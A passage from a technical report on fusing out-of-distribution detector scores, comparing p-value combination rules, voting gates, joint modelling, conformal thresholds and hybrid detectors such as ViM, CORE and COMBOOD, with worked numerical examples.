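The simplest rule is a weighted sum of standardised scores, S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, and the main difficulty is choosing the weights without OOD data. With a product, S = s₁·s₂, changing the units of one score doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same number. Adding a constant to a score does change the ranking, and the scores must be positive. A product also acts as a soft gate, since a score near zero from one detector suppresses a high score from the other. A member at chance does this at random.

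The rules for p-values come from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining separate studies. Samuel Stouffer and his co-authors introduced theirs in a footnote to a 1949 book on American soldiers, according to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007). For k detectors, with p₍ᵢ₎ as the i-th smallest p-value, the four most common rules are these:

| Rule | Combined quantity | Its distribution on ID inputs, if the p-values are independent |
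|---|---|---|
| Fisher | −2·Σ ln pᵢ | chi-squared with 2k degrees of freedom |
| Stouffer | Σ Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) / √k | standard normal |
| Tippett | min pᵢ | Beta(1, k) |
| Simes | smallest value of (k/i)·p₍ᵢ₎ | uniform |

The last column converts each quantity back into a single p-value. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) gives the first three distributions. For two detectors, Fisher's combined p-value is t·(1 − ln t), where t is the product p₁p₂. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that Tippett's is 1 − (1 − min p)².

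Suppose a strong detector gives an image a p-value of 0.01 and an uninformative one gives it 0.5. Fisher's rule multiplies the two to get 0.005, which gives a combined p-value of 0.005 × (1 − ln 0.005) ≈ 0.031. Stouffer's rule converts them to z-scores of 2.33 and 0 and divides the sum by √2 to get 1.645, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.050. Tippett's rule gives 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.020. All three results are weaker evidence than the strong detector's 0.01 alone.

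| Rule | 0.01 and 0.50 | 0.06 and 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Stouffer | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Tippett | 0.020 | 0.116 |
| Simes | 0.020 | 0.060 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules turn two borderline p-values of 0.06 into a clear result, because two independent detectors rarely both give p-values that low on an ID image. Tippett's rule ignores this agreement and raises the smaller p-value to correct for running two tests. It works better when only one detector finds evidence that the image is OOD. If a specialist detector gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other gives 0.5, Tippett's rule returns 0.0002, Fisher's 0.0005 and Stouffer's 0.0043. With only 999 calibration inputs, though, the specialist's p-value could never fall below 0.001, and much of this advantage would be lost.

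Adding more uninformative members weakens the combined evidence further. If nine of them, each with a p-value of 0.5, join the strong detector at 0.01, the combined p-value rises to 0.096 under Tippett's rule, 0.23 under Stouffer's and 0.36 under Fisher's.

### How many OOD inputs each rule catches

A chance-level detector's p-values on OOD inputs vary randomly rather than always equaling 0.5. The Gaussian model from the earlier discussion of chance-level scores gives the average loss in detection from adding such a detector. In this model, a base detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches 57% of OOD inputs when it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. The table shows the percentage of OOD inputs caught after adding one independent partner, with the overall false-alarm rate kept at 5%.

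| Rule | Partner at chance | Partner as good as the base |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 36% | 82% |
| Fisher | 44% | 80% |
| Tippett | 46% | 69% |
| Flag only if both exceed their thresholds | 19% | 73% |

Every rule loses performance with the useless partner and gains with the good one. Requiring both alarms loses far more than the other rules when the partner is useless. Fisher's rule is a reasonable compromise here because it does two points worse than Stouffer's with the good partner but eight points better with the useless one.

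No rule is best in general. In 1954 Allan Birnbaum proved that any rule in which a lower p-value never weakens the evidence is optimal against some alternative. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) identifies those alternatives for the common rules. Stouffer's rule is best when every score is Gaussian and shifts by the same amount. Fisher's rule is best when the p-values follow a Beta(a, 1) distribution with a below 1, which peaks sharply near zero. In the paper's simulations, Fisher's rule did best when the test statistics were surprisingly large and did poorly when they were surprisingly small.

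Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are sceptical of Tippett's rule, which uses the minimum p-value. It is exactly optimal if one p-value is unusually small and all the others are spread evenly above it, a strange form of dependence that they consider very hard to justify in practice. The rule could still suit specialist detectors, because the minimum p-value roughly approximates the sum of exponentials that Bansal and Pepe found best for disease subtypes.

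Statisticians also disagree about which rule to use by default. *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) cites work showing that Fisher's rule is optimal for independent tests under mild conditions, but it also cites others who recommend Stouffer's. For OOD detection, the choice depends on how the p-values of future OOD inputs will be distributed, which cannot be determined from ID data.

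Giving a weak detector a smaller weight limits how much it can worsen the combined score. The weighted form of Stouffer's rule is Σ wᵢ·Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ²). With weights of 1 and 0.3, p-values of 0.01 and 0.5 combine to 0.013, compared with 0.050 under equal weights, while p-values of 0.06 and 0.06 combine to 0.026, compared with 0.014. An engineer who suspects that one detector is weak can therefore give up some of the possible gain when both detectors find evidence, in return for a much smaller loss when the weak one finds none.

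### Gates and votes

Some systems merge decisions instead of scores. Each detector has its own threshold, and the system flags an input if any detector objects, if most do, or if all do. Suppose there are three detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The combined rate depends on how much their false alarms overlap:

| Flag the input if | Independent detectors | Upper limit under any dependence |
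|---|---|---|
| any detector objects | 14.3% | 15% |
| at least two object | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| all three object | 0.01% | 5% |

The upper limits follow from a 1978 result by Bernhard Rüger, which *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes. Rüger's result is that K/k times the k-th smallest of K p-values is a valid p-value, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

Under "flag if any", a chance-level member adds 5% false alarms and catches almost nothing extra. Under "flag if all", it blocks 95% of the base detector's correct alarms. Loosening both detectors' thresholds until the combined false-alarm rate is back at 5% recovers only part of that loss, which is why the catch rate in the previous table is 19%.

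The name of a combination rule can mislead. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, describes a "conjunctive" gate for tabular data that passes a record only if an isolation forest, a local outlier factor and a nearest-neighbour detector all accept it, so it flags a record if any of them rejects it. Ali sets each threshold for 5% false alarms and notes that this gives no joint guarantee. On real income records with a favourable outcome, the detectors flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so the combined gate must have flagged between 7.1% and 17.9%, depending on the overlap.

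In the majority vote from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024), all detectors use thresholds at the same ID quantile, and a tie counts as OOD. With two detectors, an input is therefore flagged if either one flags it. With three, a detector that performs at chance votes "ID" about 95% of the time at the usual threshold, so both of the others nearly always have to vote "OOD" for an input to be flagged.

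### Modelling the scores jointly

Novello and colleagues also combine scores through their joint distribution. They compute

F(y₁, …, y_d) = share of ID inputs with s₁ ≤ y₁, …, and s_d ≤ y_d,

and flag an input if F exceeds a threshold. F can never be larger than the share of ID inputs below any single one of the scores. An input at the median of a useless detector therefore has an F of at most 0.5, however extreme its base score. For independent scores F is a product, so the pair with p-values 0.01 and 0.50 gets 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.157. Two values of 0.06 give 0.007. This rule rewards agreement even more than Stouffer's does and suffers more from a chance member.

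Counting ID inputs gives a coarse estimate of F when there are many detectors. The alternative is a copula, a function C that joins separate distributions into a joint one, F = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d)). Novello and colleagues fit a standard distribution to each score and then a copula to the dependence between scores. This estimate is smoother but depends on choosing suitable families of distributions.

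Novello and colleagues' other approach extends quantiles to several dimensions, because score vectors have no obvious order from low to high. They place reference points on nested spherical shells around the origin, restricted to positive coordinates. They then use optimal transport to pair these points with the ID score vectors so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. An ID vector paired with a point on an outer shell gets a high quantile. They take the convex hull of all vectors below a chosen quantile as the ID region, then enlarge it so that raising a score can never make an input look less OOD.

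With this region, one very high score is enough to raise an alarm, even if the other detector's score is low. Adding a useless detector still hurts performance, because some of the permitted false alarms are now ID inputs that are extreme only on the useless score.

### Correlated scores

The p-values in the worked examples were independent, but detectors on the same network usually aren't. An odd-looking ID image may raise several scores at once, and Fisher's rule would count the same oddity more than once. Dadalto and colleagues use a correction that Morton Brown proposed in 1975. It replaces the chi-squared distribution of Fisher's sum T with a scaled one, c·χ²(k′), where

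c = Var(T) / (2·E[T]) and k′ = 2·E[T]² / Var(T),

with the mean and variance estimated on ID data.

If two copies of the same detector both give a p-value of 0.06, Fisher's uncorrected rule returns 0.024 because it treats the second copy as new evidence. For identical copies, E[T] is 4 and Var(T) is 16, so c = 2 and k′ = 2, and the corrected p-value is 0.06, the same as for one copy.

Brown's correction changes how T is converted into a p-value, which changes the threshold. It doesn't change T itself, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. Joachim Hartung's correction for Stouffer's rule also preserves the ranking, because it only divides the sum by a larger constant. Neither correction can improve the ranking if a weak member has made it worse.

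To change the ranking, one has to change what is added. Residual fusion adds only the remainder e from the Gaussian model, the part of the weak score that the base score doesn't predict. With both scores standardised on ID data and r as their ID correlation,

e = z₂ − r·z₁ and S = z₁ + b·e.

Multiplying out gives S = (1 − b·r)·z₁ + b·z₂, which is still a weighted sum with positive weights when b·r < 1. Adding the residual therefore helps only if d₂ > r·d₁, the break-even condition derived earlier. Suppose a chance-level score has a correlation of 0.6 with a base score whose AUROC is 0.760. Adding the chance-level score's residual with a weight of 0.3, the weight De la Jara and colleagues use, lowers the AUROC to 0.714.

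When the relation between the scores isn't linear, one can instead rank the weak score only among ID inputs with a similar base score. On ID data, the resulting conditional p-value is independent of the base detector's p-value, as Fisher's and Stouffer's rules assume. This method needs enough calibration inputs at every level of the base score.

### A likelihood-ratio rule for many scores

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) proposes a rule between the sum and the minimum. It uses networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of one image but not for different images. CSI, an existing detector of this type, computes three scores for each of four rotations of the image and combines the twelve with a hand-made formula. The paper replaces this formula with a statistical test.

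They turn each score into a rank and the rank into a z-value. On ID inputs, they model the z-values as independent standard normals. On OOD inputs, each mean is higher by an unknown amount of at least ε. Since the means are unknown, the likelihood ratio cannot be computed directly, so their generalised likelihood-ratio test (GLRT) uses the means that fit the input best. With higher values meaning more likely OOD, each detector contributes

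½z² if z ≥ ε, and ε·z − ½ε² if z < ε,

and the fused score is the sum. With their ε of 0.25, a detector at z = 2 adds 2.0 while one at z = −2 subtracts only 0.53. In Stouffer's sum, the two would cancel. The GLRT thus lets strong alarms through and limits how far a silent member can pull the total down.

Reehorst and Schniter tested the rules on 24 scores, using CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as ID data. In a harder test, they trained on nine CIFAR-10 classes and treated the tenth as OOD. The average AUROCs were:

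| Rule | CIFAR-10 against other datasets | SVHN against other datasets | One CIFAR-10 class left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLRT | 96.77 | 99.28 | 82.39 |
| Fisher | 96.70 | 99.26 | 81.47 |
| Stouffer | 96.70 | 99.16 | 81.77 |
| Simes | 95.64 | 98.89 | 81.72 |

The GLRT's lead on whole datasets is tiny, and the tables have no error bars. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a 5% false-alarm rate, Stouffer's rule detected slightly more OOD inputs than the GLRT, 86.3% against 86.2%. Simes's rule detected only 80.1%, which suggests that many of the 24 scores carried useful evidence that the extreme ones lacked. In the left-out-class test, the GLRT leads by about 0.6 points.

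The choice of members mattered more than the choice of rule. In the left-out-class test, the GLRT on four scores from one good classifier reached 84.52, and adding 20 other scores lowered it to 82.39. On the unrotated image, the good classifier's score had an average AUROC of 82.40, while the other score types ranged from 60.16 to 72.50.

One Mahalanobis score did much better on cars than the averages suggest. When cars were the missing class, it reached 77.10 alone, compared with 58.68 for the good score. Adding the 20 scores raised the GLRT's result on cars only from 59.71 to 60.99, far below the Mahalanobis score alone. Part of the reason may be that the test treats all 24 scores as independent, so it counts groups of similar weak scores as separate pieces of evidence. Reehorst and Schniter acknowledge that the independence assumption is unrealistic and that their method gives no guidance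 on which scores to combine.

### Choosing the threshold, and what the guarantee covers

The most reliable way to set a threshold is to treat the fused score as a new detector and rank each new input's score against the scores of calibration inputs, which are ID inputs not used to build the detector. The same formula as before then gives a conformal p-value. If the new input and the calibration inputs come from the same distribution, flagging p ≤ 0.05 gives at most 5% false alarms on average. This limit holds even when the members are correlated, because correlation affects the calibration inputs and new inputs in the same way.

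The average here is over many possible calibration sets, but a deployed system has only one. With v calibration inputs and a threshold a, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(l, v + 1 − l) distribution, where l is (v + 1)·a rounded down. Reehorst and Schniter use this distribution to pick a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a chosen probability. Being 90% sure that the rate is below 5% requires a threshold of about 0.041 with 1,000 calibration inputs and about 0.020 with 100. At a threshold of 0.020, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 40% of OOD inputs, compared with 57% at 0.05.

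Sometimes only the separate p-values are available and nobody knows how they depend on one another. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that this dependence is often difficult to infer. Vovk and Wang give merging functions that remain valid whatever it is:

- twice the arithmetic mean
- e ≈ 2.72 times the geometric mean, or exactly twice for two p-values
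- e·ln K times the harmonic mean of K p-values, for K above 2
- K times the minimum, known as the Bonferroni method

The multipliers affect the threshold, not the ranking, but they can cause missed detections. For two detectors, twice the mean is p₁ + p₂, so a useless detector with a p-value of 0.5 prevents an alarm however small the other p-value is. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, the arithmetic and geometric means performed better for very similar tests, and Bonferroni performed better for nearly independent ones.

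Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, applied these functions to language models specialised in medicine. Their score measures the smallest number of neurons in a layer that they must switch off to change the model's answer. On EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye medicine, three layers had AUROCs of 0.77, 0.61 and 0.56 at detecting questions about COVID-19. Combining their p-values by arithmetic mean gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the two weaker layers appear to have helped. The geometric mean gave 0.80 and Bonferroni only 0.67, which is below the best single layer. On MentaLLaMA, a model for mental health, a majority vote had an AUROC of only 0.55, although every layer had at least 0.74.

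Some of the gain may have another cause. For many questions the answer never changed, which left a layer without a p-value, so the merged score used only the layers that had one. The best layer's AUROC also rose from 0.53 with its raw score to 0.77 with its p-value. This increase is unexplained, since converting a score to a p-value shouldn't improve its ranking.

The false-alarm rate stayed within its bound on EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it on MentaLLaMA at some high thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative calibration data. They also multiply the harmonic mean by ln K, which is about 1.1 for three layers. The exact factor from Vovk and Wang's formula is about 2.75, so the harmonic-mean version has no guarantee.

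Even a correct guarantee covers only false alarms on ID data. A detector that outputs random numbers has valid conformal p-values, but at the 5% level it flags 5% of ID inputs and only 5% of OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) warns that controlling false alarms in this way often leaves little power to detect OOD inputs. Merging many weak detectors with a valid function can therefore produce a system that meets its false-alarm guarantee but detects almost no OOD inputs.

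A guarantee for each input also does not prevent most alarms from being false. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, a 0.90 detector at the 5% level raises about 57 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest of the m p-values is at most i·α/m, and flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that conformal p-values around any score can support such control. But they need a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value is below about 0.001, so for α = 0.1 the procedure flags either at least 100 of the 10,000 inputs or none.

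## Which signals are complementary, and how can one tell before seeing OOD data?

A second detector is most likely to complement the first if it uses information the first discards, makes a different assumption about what normal features look like, or uses knowledge from outside the first network. Researchers have built hybrids on each principle, and in many of them a clearly weaker score improves the stronger one. With only ID data, one can measure whether two scores are correlated on normal inputs, but not whether both detectors miss the same OOD inputs, and the gain depends heavily on that overlap.

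### Evidence that the logits leave out

A classifier's last layer computes its logits from the feature vector x as ℓ = Wᵀx + b. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so x can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A confidence score computed from the logits cannot detect such a change. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that these directions contain useful evidence. On BiT, a large convolutional network, an older score that measures only the angle between x and the directions that affect the logits had an AUROC of 95.50 on textures, higher than the logit-based scores in the same comparison.

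ViM combines this kind of evidence with the logits in four steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the bias b disappears, and find the directions in which the training features vary most.
2. Measure the residual r(x), the length of the part of x that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply r(x) by a constant α, the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual.
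4. Add α·r(x) to the logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and use the softmax probability of that class as the OOD score.

The result ranks inputs in the same order as

α·r(x) − log Σ exp(ℓᵢ).

The second term is the Energy score, so ViM is a weighted sum of Energy and the residual, and the residual's weight α can be computed from ID data alone. But α only matches the residual's average to that of the largest logit, while a score's influence in a sum depends on its spread. Suppose the largest logit averages 20, the Energy score has a standard deviation of 4, and the residual averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Then α is 2, and the residual has half of Energy's weight in standardised terms. If the residual's standard deviation were 4, it would have twice Energy's weight.

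Wang and colleagues combined the two because each lacks some information. The residual does not measure which class an input resembles, and they give this as the reason for its poorer results on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs that requires fine distinctions. On BiT, ViM averaged 90.91 over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.62 for the best of the other detectors.

Later tests show that the gain depends on the OOD images. Yang and colleagues report almost equal average AUROCs on ResNet-50, 82.0 for Energy and 82.4 for ViM. But ViM raises the AUROC from 84.9 to 96.9 on textures and lowers it from 70.3 to 63.1 on SSB-hard. On ViT-B/16, ViM has a lower average than Energy, 77.4 against 79.3.

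*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual as using feature information that the projection to the logits loses. This can't explain why a residual helps in every model. ViT-B/16, for example, has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its logits normally determine its features completely. A residual can still improve on Energy in this model, because Energy compresses all 1,000 logits into one number. The residual's value depends on the information that the base score discards, which can be much more than the projection to the logits discards.

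### Splitting the feature vector in two

ViM measures the length of the leftover part of the feature vector. CORE, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, uses its direction. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, CORE splits the features z into a part along w and an orthogonal rest:

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²)·w and z⊥ = z − z∥.

For each class, Yang and colleagues average z⊥ over some training images and scale the result to length 1, which gives a typical direction μ. About 13 images per class are enough on ImageNet. A new input gets two scores, the Energy score and −cos(z⊥, μ), using the μ of the predicted class. CORE standardises both scores on ID data and adds them with equal weights.

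A three-dimensional example shows what the second score can detect. Suppose the class "cat" has w = (1, 0, 0) and μ = (0, 1, 0). A real cat with features (3, 4, 0) has z⊥ = (0, 4, 0), which points along μ, so its cosine is 1. An OOD image with features (3, 0, 4) has the same cat logit and a feature vector of the same length, but its cosine is 0.

Yang and colleagues tested both parts on five classifiers, the first two trained on CIFAR-100 and the other three on ImageNet. The AUROCs below are averages over eight OOD datasets. The forecast column gives estimates from the earlier Gaussian model, which uses the two separate AUROCs and the reported correlations within ID and OOD inputs.

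| Classifier | Energy | Direction score | CORE | Correlation on ID inputs | Gaussian forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 0.08 | 85.3 |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.49 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.32 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.07 | 88.2 |
| Swin-B | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.06 | 93.3 |

CORE combines Energy with a direction score and beats the better of the two on every classifier, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. On ResNet-18, the direction score is 5 points worse than Energy, but adding it still improves on Energy by 1.8 points. CORE averages 84.9 across the five classifiers, ahead of the 16 other detectors in the comparison, although it isn't the best on either CIFAR-100 model. Adding the direction score can also lower the result on particular datasets, as on SSB-hard with ResNet-50, where Energy alone reaches 70.3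 and CORE 67.6.

The same experiments show that the stronger base detector doesn't always give the better combination. On Swin-B, MSP alone scores 85.0 and Energy 84.0, but adding the direction score raises them to 88.9 and 90.7. The order also reverses on ViT-B/16. One possible reason is that Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, while MSP loses it because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

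### Do orthogonal parts fail independently?

Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail approximately independently because z∥ and z⊥ are orthogonal by construction. But orthogonality between two parts of a vector does not imply that scores computed from them vary independently across inputs. For example, if the parts have lengths 3 and 4 for one input and 6 and 8 for another, the lengths rise together even though each pair is orthogonal. CORE avoids this particular link because a cosine does not depend on length.

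The two scores are also linked because Energy depends partly on z⊥, which the direction score measures. The predicted class's logit depends only on z∥, but Energy uses the logits of all classes, and the other classes' weight vectors generally overlap with z⊥. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and expect it to be limited when training has spread the class weight vectors evenly apart.

Their correlations don't establish independence either. The main text gives 0.30 for ResNet-18 with house numbers as OOD data and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult images. These figures probably pool ID and OOD inputs, which inflates the correlation between two useful scores. The supplement reports the two groups separately, and the correlation on ID inputs is 0.08 for ResNet-18 but 0.49 for WideResNet. How strongly the scores correlate can therefore depend on the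 network, even when they are constructed the same way.

Low correlation did not predict the largest gain. Of the five classifiers, WideResNet has the highest correlation between the two scores, and also the largest improvement of CORE over the better score. On the other four, CORE falls 2 to 4 points short of the Gaussian forecast, perhaps because the scores are not Gaussian or because both do poorly on the same OOD datasets. For example, suppose two uncorrelated scores each have an AUROC of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.93 on another, an average of 0.78. Under the Gaussian model, their sum averages 0.90 if they are weak on different datasets, but only 0.82 if they are weak on the same one.

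Adding CORE's two scores averaged 84.9, compared with 83.8 for taking the more suspicious of the two. Yang and colleagues say that the sum flags an input if either part is anomalous, which describes the second rule much better. The sum's higher average suggests that moderate evidence from both scores also helps.

### Different assumptions about the features

Two detectors can also complement each other by modelling normal inputs differently. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2024), in *COMBOOD*, combine a Mahalanobis distance, which assumes one Gaussian cloud, with a nearest-neighbour distance, which assumes no particular shape. With D for the first distance, k for the second and n for the number of feature dimensions, the OOD score is, apart from a constant,

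½·D² + √n·log k.

The square root fixes the balance between the two terms without any OOD data. With 512 dimensions, doubling the neighbour distance counts as much as raising D² by about 31. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that this balance isn't derived from data.

The best version also gives the two distances different inputs. KNN uses the penultimate features scaled to length 1. The Mahalanobis distance uses only the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer, so it includes information from early layers and retains information about magnitude that the scaling removes. These are the AUROCs of each distance alone and of the two combined, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

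| ID data and shift | Mahalanobis | KNN | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 84.77 | 90.64 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.50 | 92.96 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 70.82 | 80.18 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 79.47 | 82.40 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 62.77 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 88.18 | 98.01 | 98.44 |

The weaker Mahalanobis score improves KNN in five of the six rows. On ImageNet near-OOD it does so despite an AUROC 18 points lower, though the gain is only 0.57. The CIFAR-100 far-OOD average hides how much the effect varies by dataset. On house numbers, Mahalanobis alone reaches 98.78 and raises KNN from 84.15 to 97.69, but on handwritten digits it reaches only 60.36 and lowers KNN from 82.36 to 77.74.

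NNGuide multiplies a confidence score by a neighbour score. In *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) observe that classifiers are unsure near the boundary between two classes but can be very confident far from all training data. A neighbour distance detects those remote inputs but may miss one near a class boundary, such as a fox that falls in the small gap between cats and dogs.

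For an input x with features z, let c(x) be its confidence, log Σ exp(ℓ). NNGuide computes the cosine similarity between z and the features of each image in a small bank of training images, multiplies each similarity by that training image's own confidence, and averages the ten largest products to get G(x). In this report's convention, the OOD score is −c(x)·G(x). An input far from the training data has low similarity to every image in the bank, so G(x) scales down its confidence.

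Park and colleagues found that NNGuide beats both Energy and KNN on all four ImageNet classifiers they tested. On MobileNet, a small convolutional network, Energy has an AUROC of 68.85, KNN 75.22 and NNGuide 81.26. On the other three, NNGuide beats the better of Energy and KNN by 2.1 to 3.1 points. However, NNGuide's second factor, G, isn't exactly KNN because it also includes the neighbours' confidence, so part of the gain could come from preferring confident training images as references.

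*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares two ways of improving GEN, a confidence score computed from the class probabilities, and only the first adds a different kind of evidence. The first multiplies GEN by KPCA, which measures how far the features lie from a curved version of the main feature subspace. The second combines GEN with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before recomputing the logits.

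| ID data | GEN | KPCA | GEN with KPCA | GEN with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.30 | 92.30 | 92.51 | 88.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.23 | 80.53 | 82.80 | 80.47 |
| ImageNet, mean of three classifiers | 85.37 | 69.04 | 85.87 | 86.00 |

KPCA is the better detector to combine with on CIFAR-100, where it is about as strong as GEN. On ImageNet it is 16 points weaker than GEN, and the two designs perform almost equally. A different kind of evidence therefore doesn't fully compensate for a much weaker detector, though even on ImageNet adding the weak score does no harm on average.

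### Rules about concepts

A third way to find a complementary signal is to use knowledge about the objects. A stop sign should be red and octagonal, so a blue one is suspicious even if the classifier's confidence is high. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) trains separate networks to recognise a traffic sign's class, colour and shape, then checks whether the three answers are consistent.

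A Markov logic network learns a weight for every rule from ID data. The logic score is minus the total weight of the rules that an input satisfies, so breaking a rule with a positive weight raises the score by that weight. The stop-sign rule has a weight of about 4.89. To include a base detector, Kirchheim and Ortmeier convert its score to a p-value and multiply the logic score by it.

The closer the product of the logic score and p is to zero, the more suspicious the image. Suppose, with invented weights, that an image satisfying every rule has a logic score of −10. If its p is 0.2, the product is −2. If the image broke a rule of weight 5, its logic score would be −5 and the product −1. If it instead satisfied every rule but had a p of 0.02, the product would be −0.2. Either signal can therefore make an image more suspicious.

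They tested the method on German traffic signs and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as hair colour. "Ensemble" is a base detector that uses several networks. "Shared" means that the class, colour and shape classifiers all use one feature extractor.

| Test | Base detector | Base alone | Logic alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, separate networks | Ensemble | 99.80 | 86.16 | 99.89 |
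| Signs, shared network | Ensemble | 99.14 | 53.61 | 98.88 |
| Faces | Ensemble | 83.43 | 84.13 | 90.42 |
| Faces | Mahalanobis | 95.12 | 84.13 | 96.01 |
| Faces | Energy | 45.24 | 84.13 | 73.89 |

With separate networks, adding the logic score cuts the ensemble's FPR95 on signs from 0.86% to 0.54%, even though the score's own FPR95 is 93.76%. A plausible explanation is that many OOD inputs break no rule and so tie with normal signs. If about 72% of OOD inputs broke a rule and no normal sign did, the AUROC would be 86%, and FPR95 would be close to 100% under Zhang and colleagues' convention, which counts OOD inputs as the positives. Such a detector misses too many OOD inputs to be the only safeguard, but it is useful alongside another detector because its alarms are reliable.

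The results on face images are more mixed. Adding the rules improves every base detector that Kirchheim and Ortmeier tried, but with Energy the combination is 10 points worse than the rules alone. They also used more than ID data to find the rules, searching 702 candidates and keeping the five that improved detection on a set of texture images. One of these rules is that heavy makeup implies grey hair, which is usually false. The method can still use it by giving it a negative weight, so that satisfying the rule counts as evidence that an image is OOD.

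### Do scores from one feature vector fail together?

Yang and colleagues object that NNGuide and COMBOOD compute both their scores from the same full feature vector, so a flaw in the vector damages both. One such flaw is hubness, in which a few stored points become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, making OOD inputs look close to the training data.

Some of their evidence supports this. On ResNet-18, NNGuide's two signals have a correlation of 0.75, and its average AUROC of 81.5 is no better than KNN's. On ResNet-50, however, NNGuide reaches 85.9, compared with 82.0 for Energy alone and 73.0 for KNN. On ViT-B/16, KNN drops to 44.8 while Energy stays at 79.3 and NNGuide at 80.0, so the two kinds of score did not fail together there.

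The case against COMBOOD is weaker. Yang and colleagues report that its Mahalanobis part is at chance on ResNet-18 and adds only noise, but in their own results on house numbers COMBOOD scores 97.9 and KNN 85.8, a gain that noise is very unlikely to produce. The best version of COMBOOD also doesn't take both distances from one feature vector. On ViT-B/16, COMBOOD scored only 71.2 with about 1% of the training images as reference data but 83.7 with all of them, so much of the poor result was due to a shortage of data.

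The traffic-sign experiment is better evidence for the objection, because Kirchheim and Ortmeier kept the rules fixed and changed only whether the networks shared a feature extractor. Sharing reduced the logic score from 86.16 to 53.61 and made the combination worse than the ensemble alone. This is probably because every training sign with stop-sign features was also red and octagonal. If the shared extractor gives an unfamiliar image similar features, all three classifiers make matching mistakes, and their outputs break no rule. Separate networks are more likely to contradict one another and so break a rule.

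The objection also applies to CORE. Both of its scores come from one feature vector, so an OOD image with exactly the same features as a training image gets the same two scores. Splitting the vector can uncover evidence that a single score missed, but it can't restore information the network discarded earlier. One way to look for that information is to use intermediate layers, as De la Jara and colleagues do.

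### What ID data can and cannot reveal

With ID data, an engineer can measure how strongly two scores correlate and how well one predicts the other. Both must be measured again for each classifier, as CORE's range of 0.06 to 0.49 shows. ID data can also test a detector's assumptions, such as whether activations are sparse enough for ASH or whether held-out images of a class share CORE's typical direction. Failing such a test is a good reason to leave a detector out, but passing is less informative because OOD inputs might satisfy the same assumption.

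Published results on other classifiers can show whether a detector is stable across architectures. In Yang and colleagues' five settings, Energy ranges from 77.2 to 84.0 and ASH from 36.8 to 83.7, which makes ASH a risky partner for an untested architecture. These comparisons use OOD images, but not the ones a deployed system will receive.

The overlap between the detectors' misses can't be measured on ID data. Suppose detectors A and B each flag 500 of 10,000 ID inputs, and 25 inputs are flagged by both, as independence predicts. Each detector also misses 40 of 100 OOD inputs, and the table gives three possibilities for which ones they miss.

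| | Same misses | Independent misses | Separate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B misses | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both miss | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Caught if either alarm counts | 60 | 84 | 100 |

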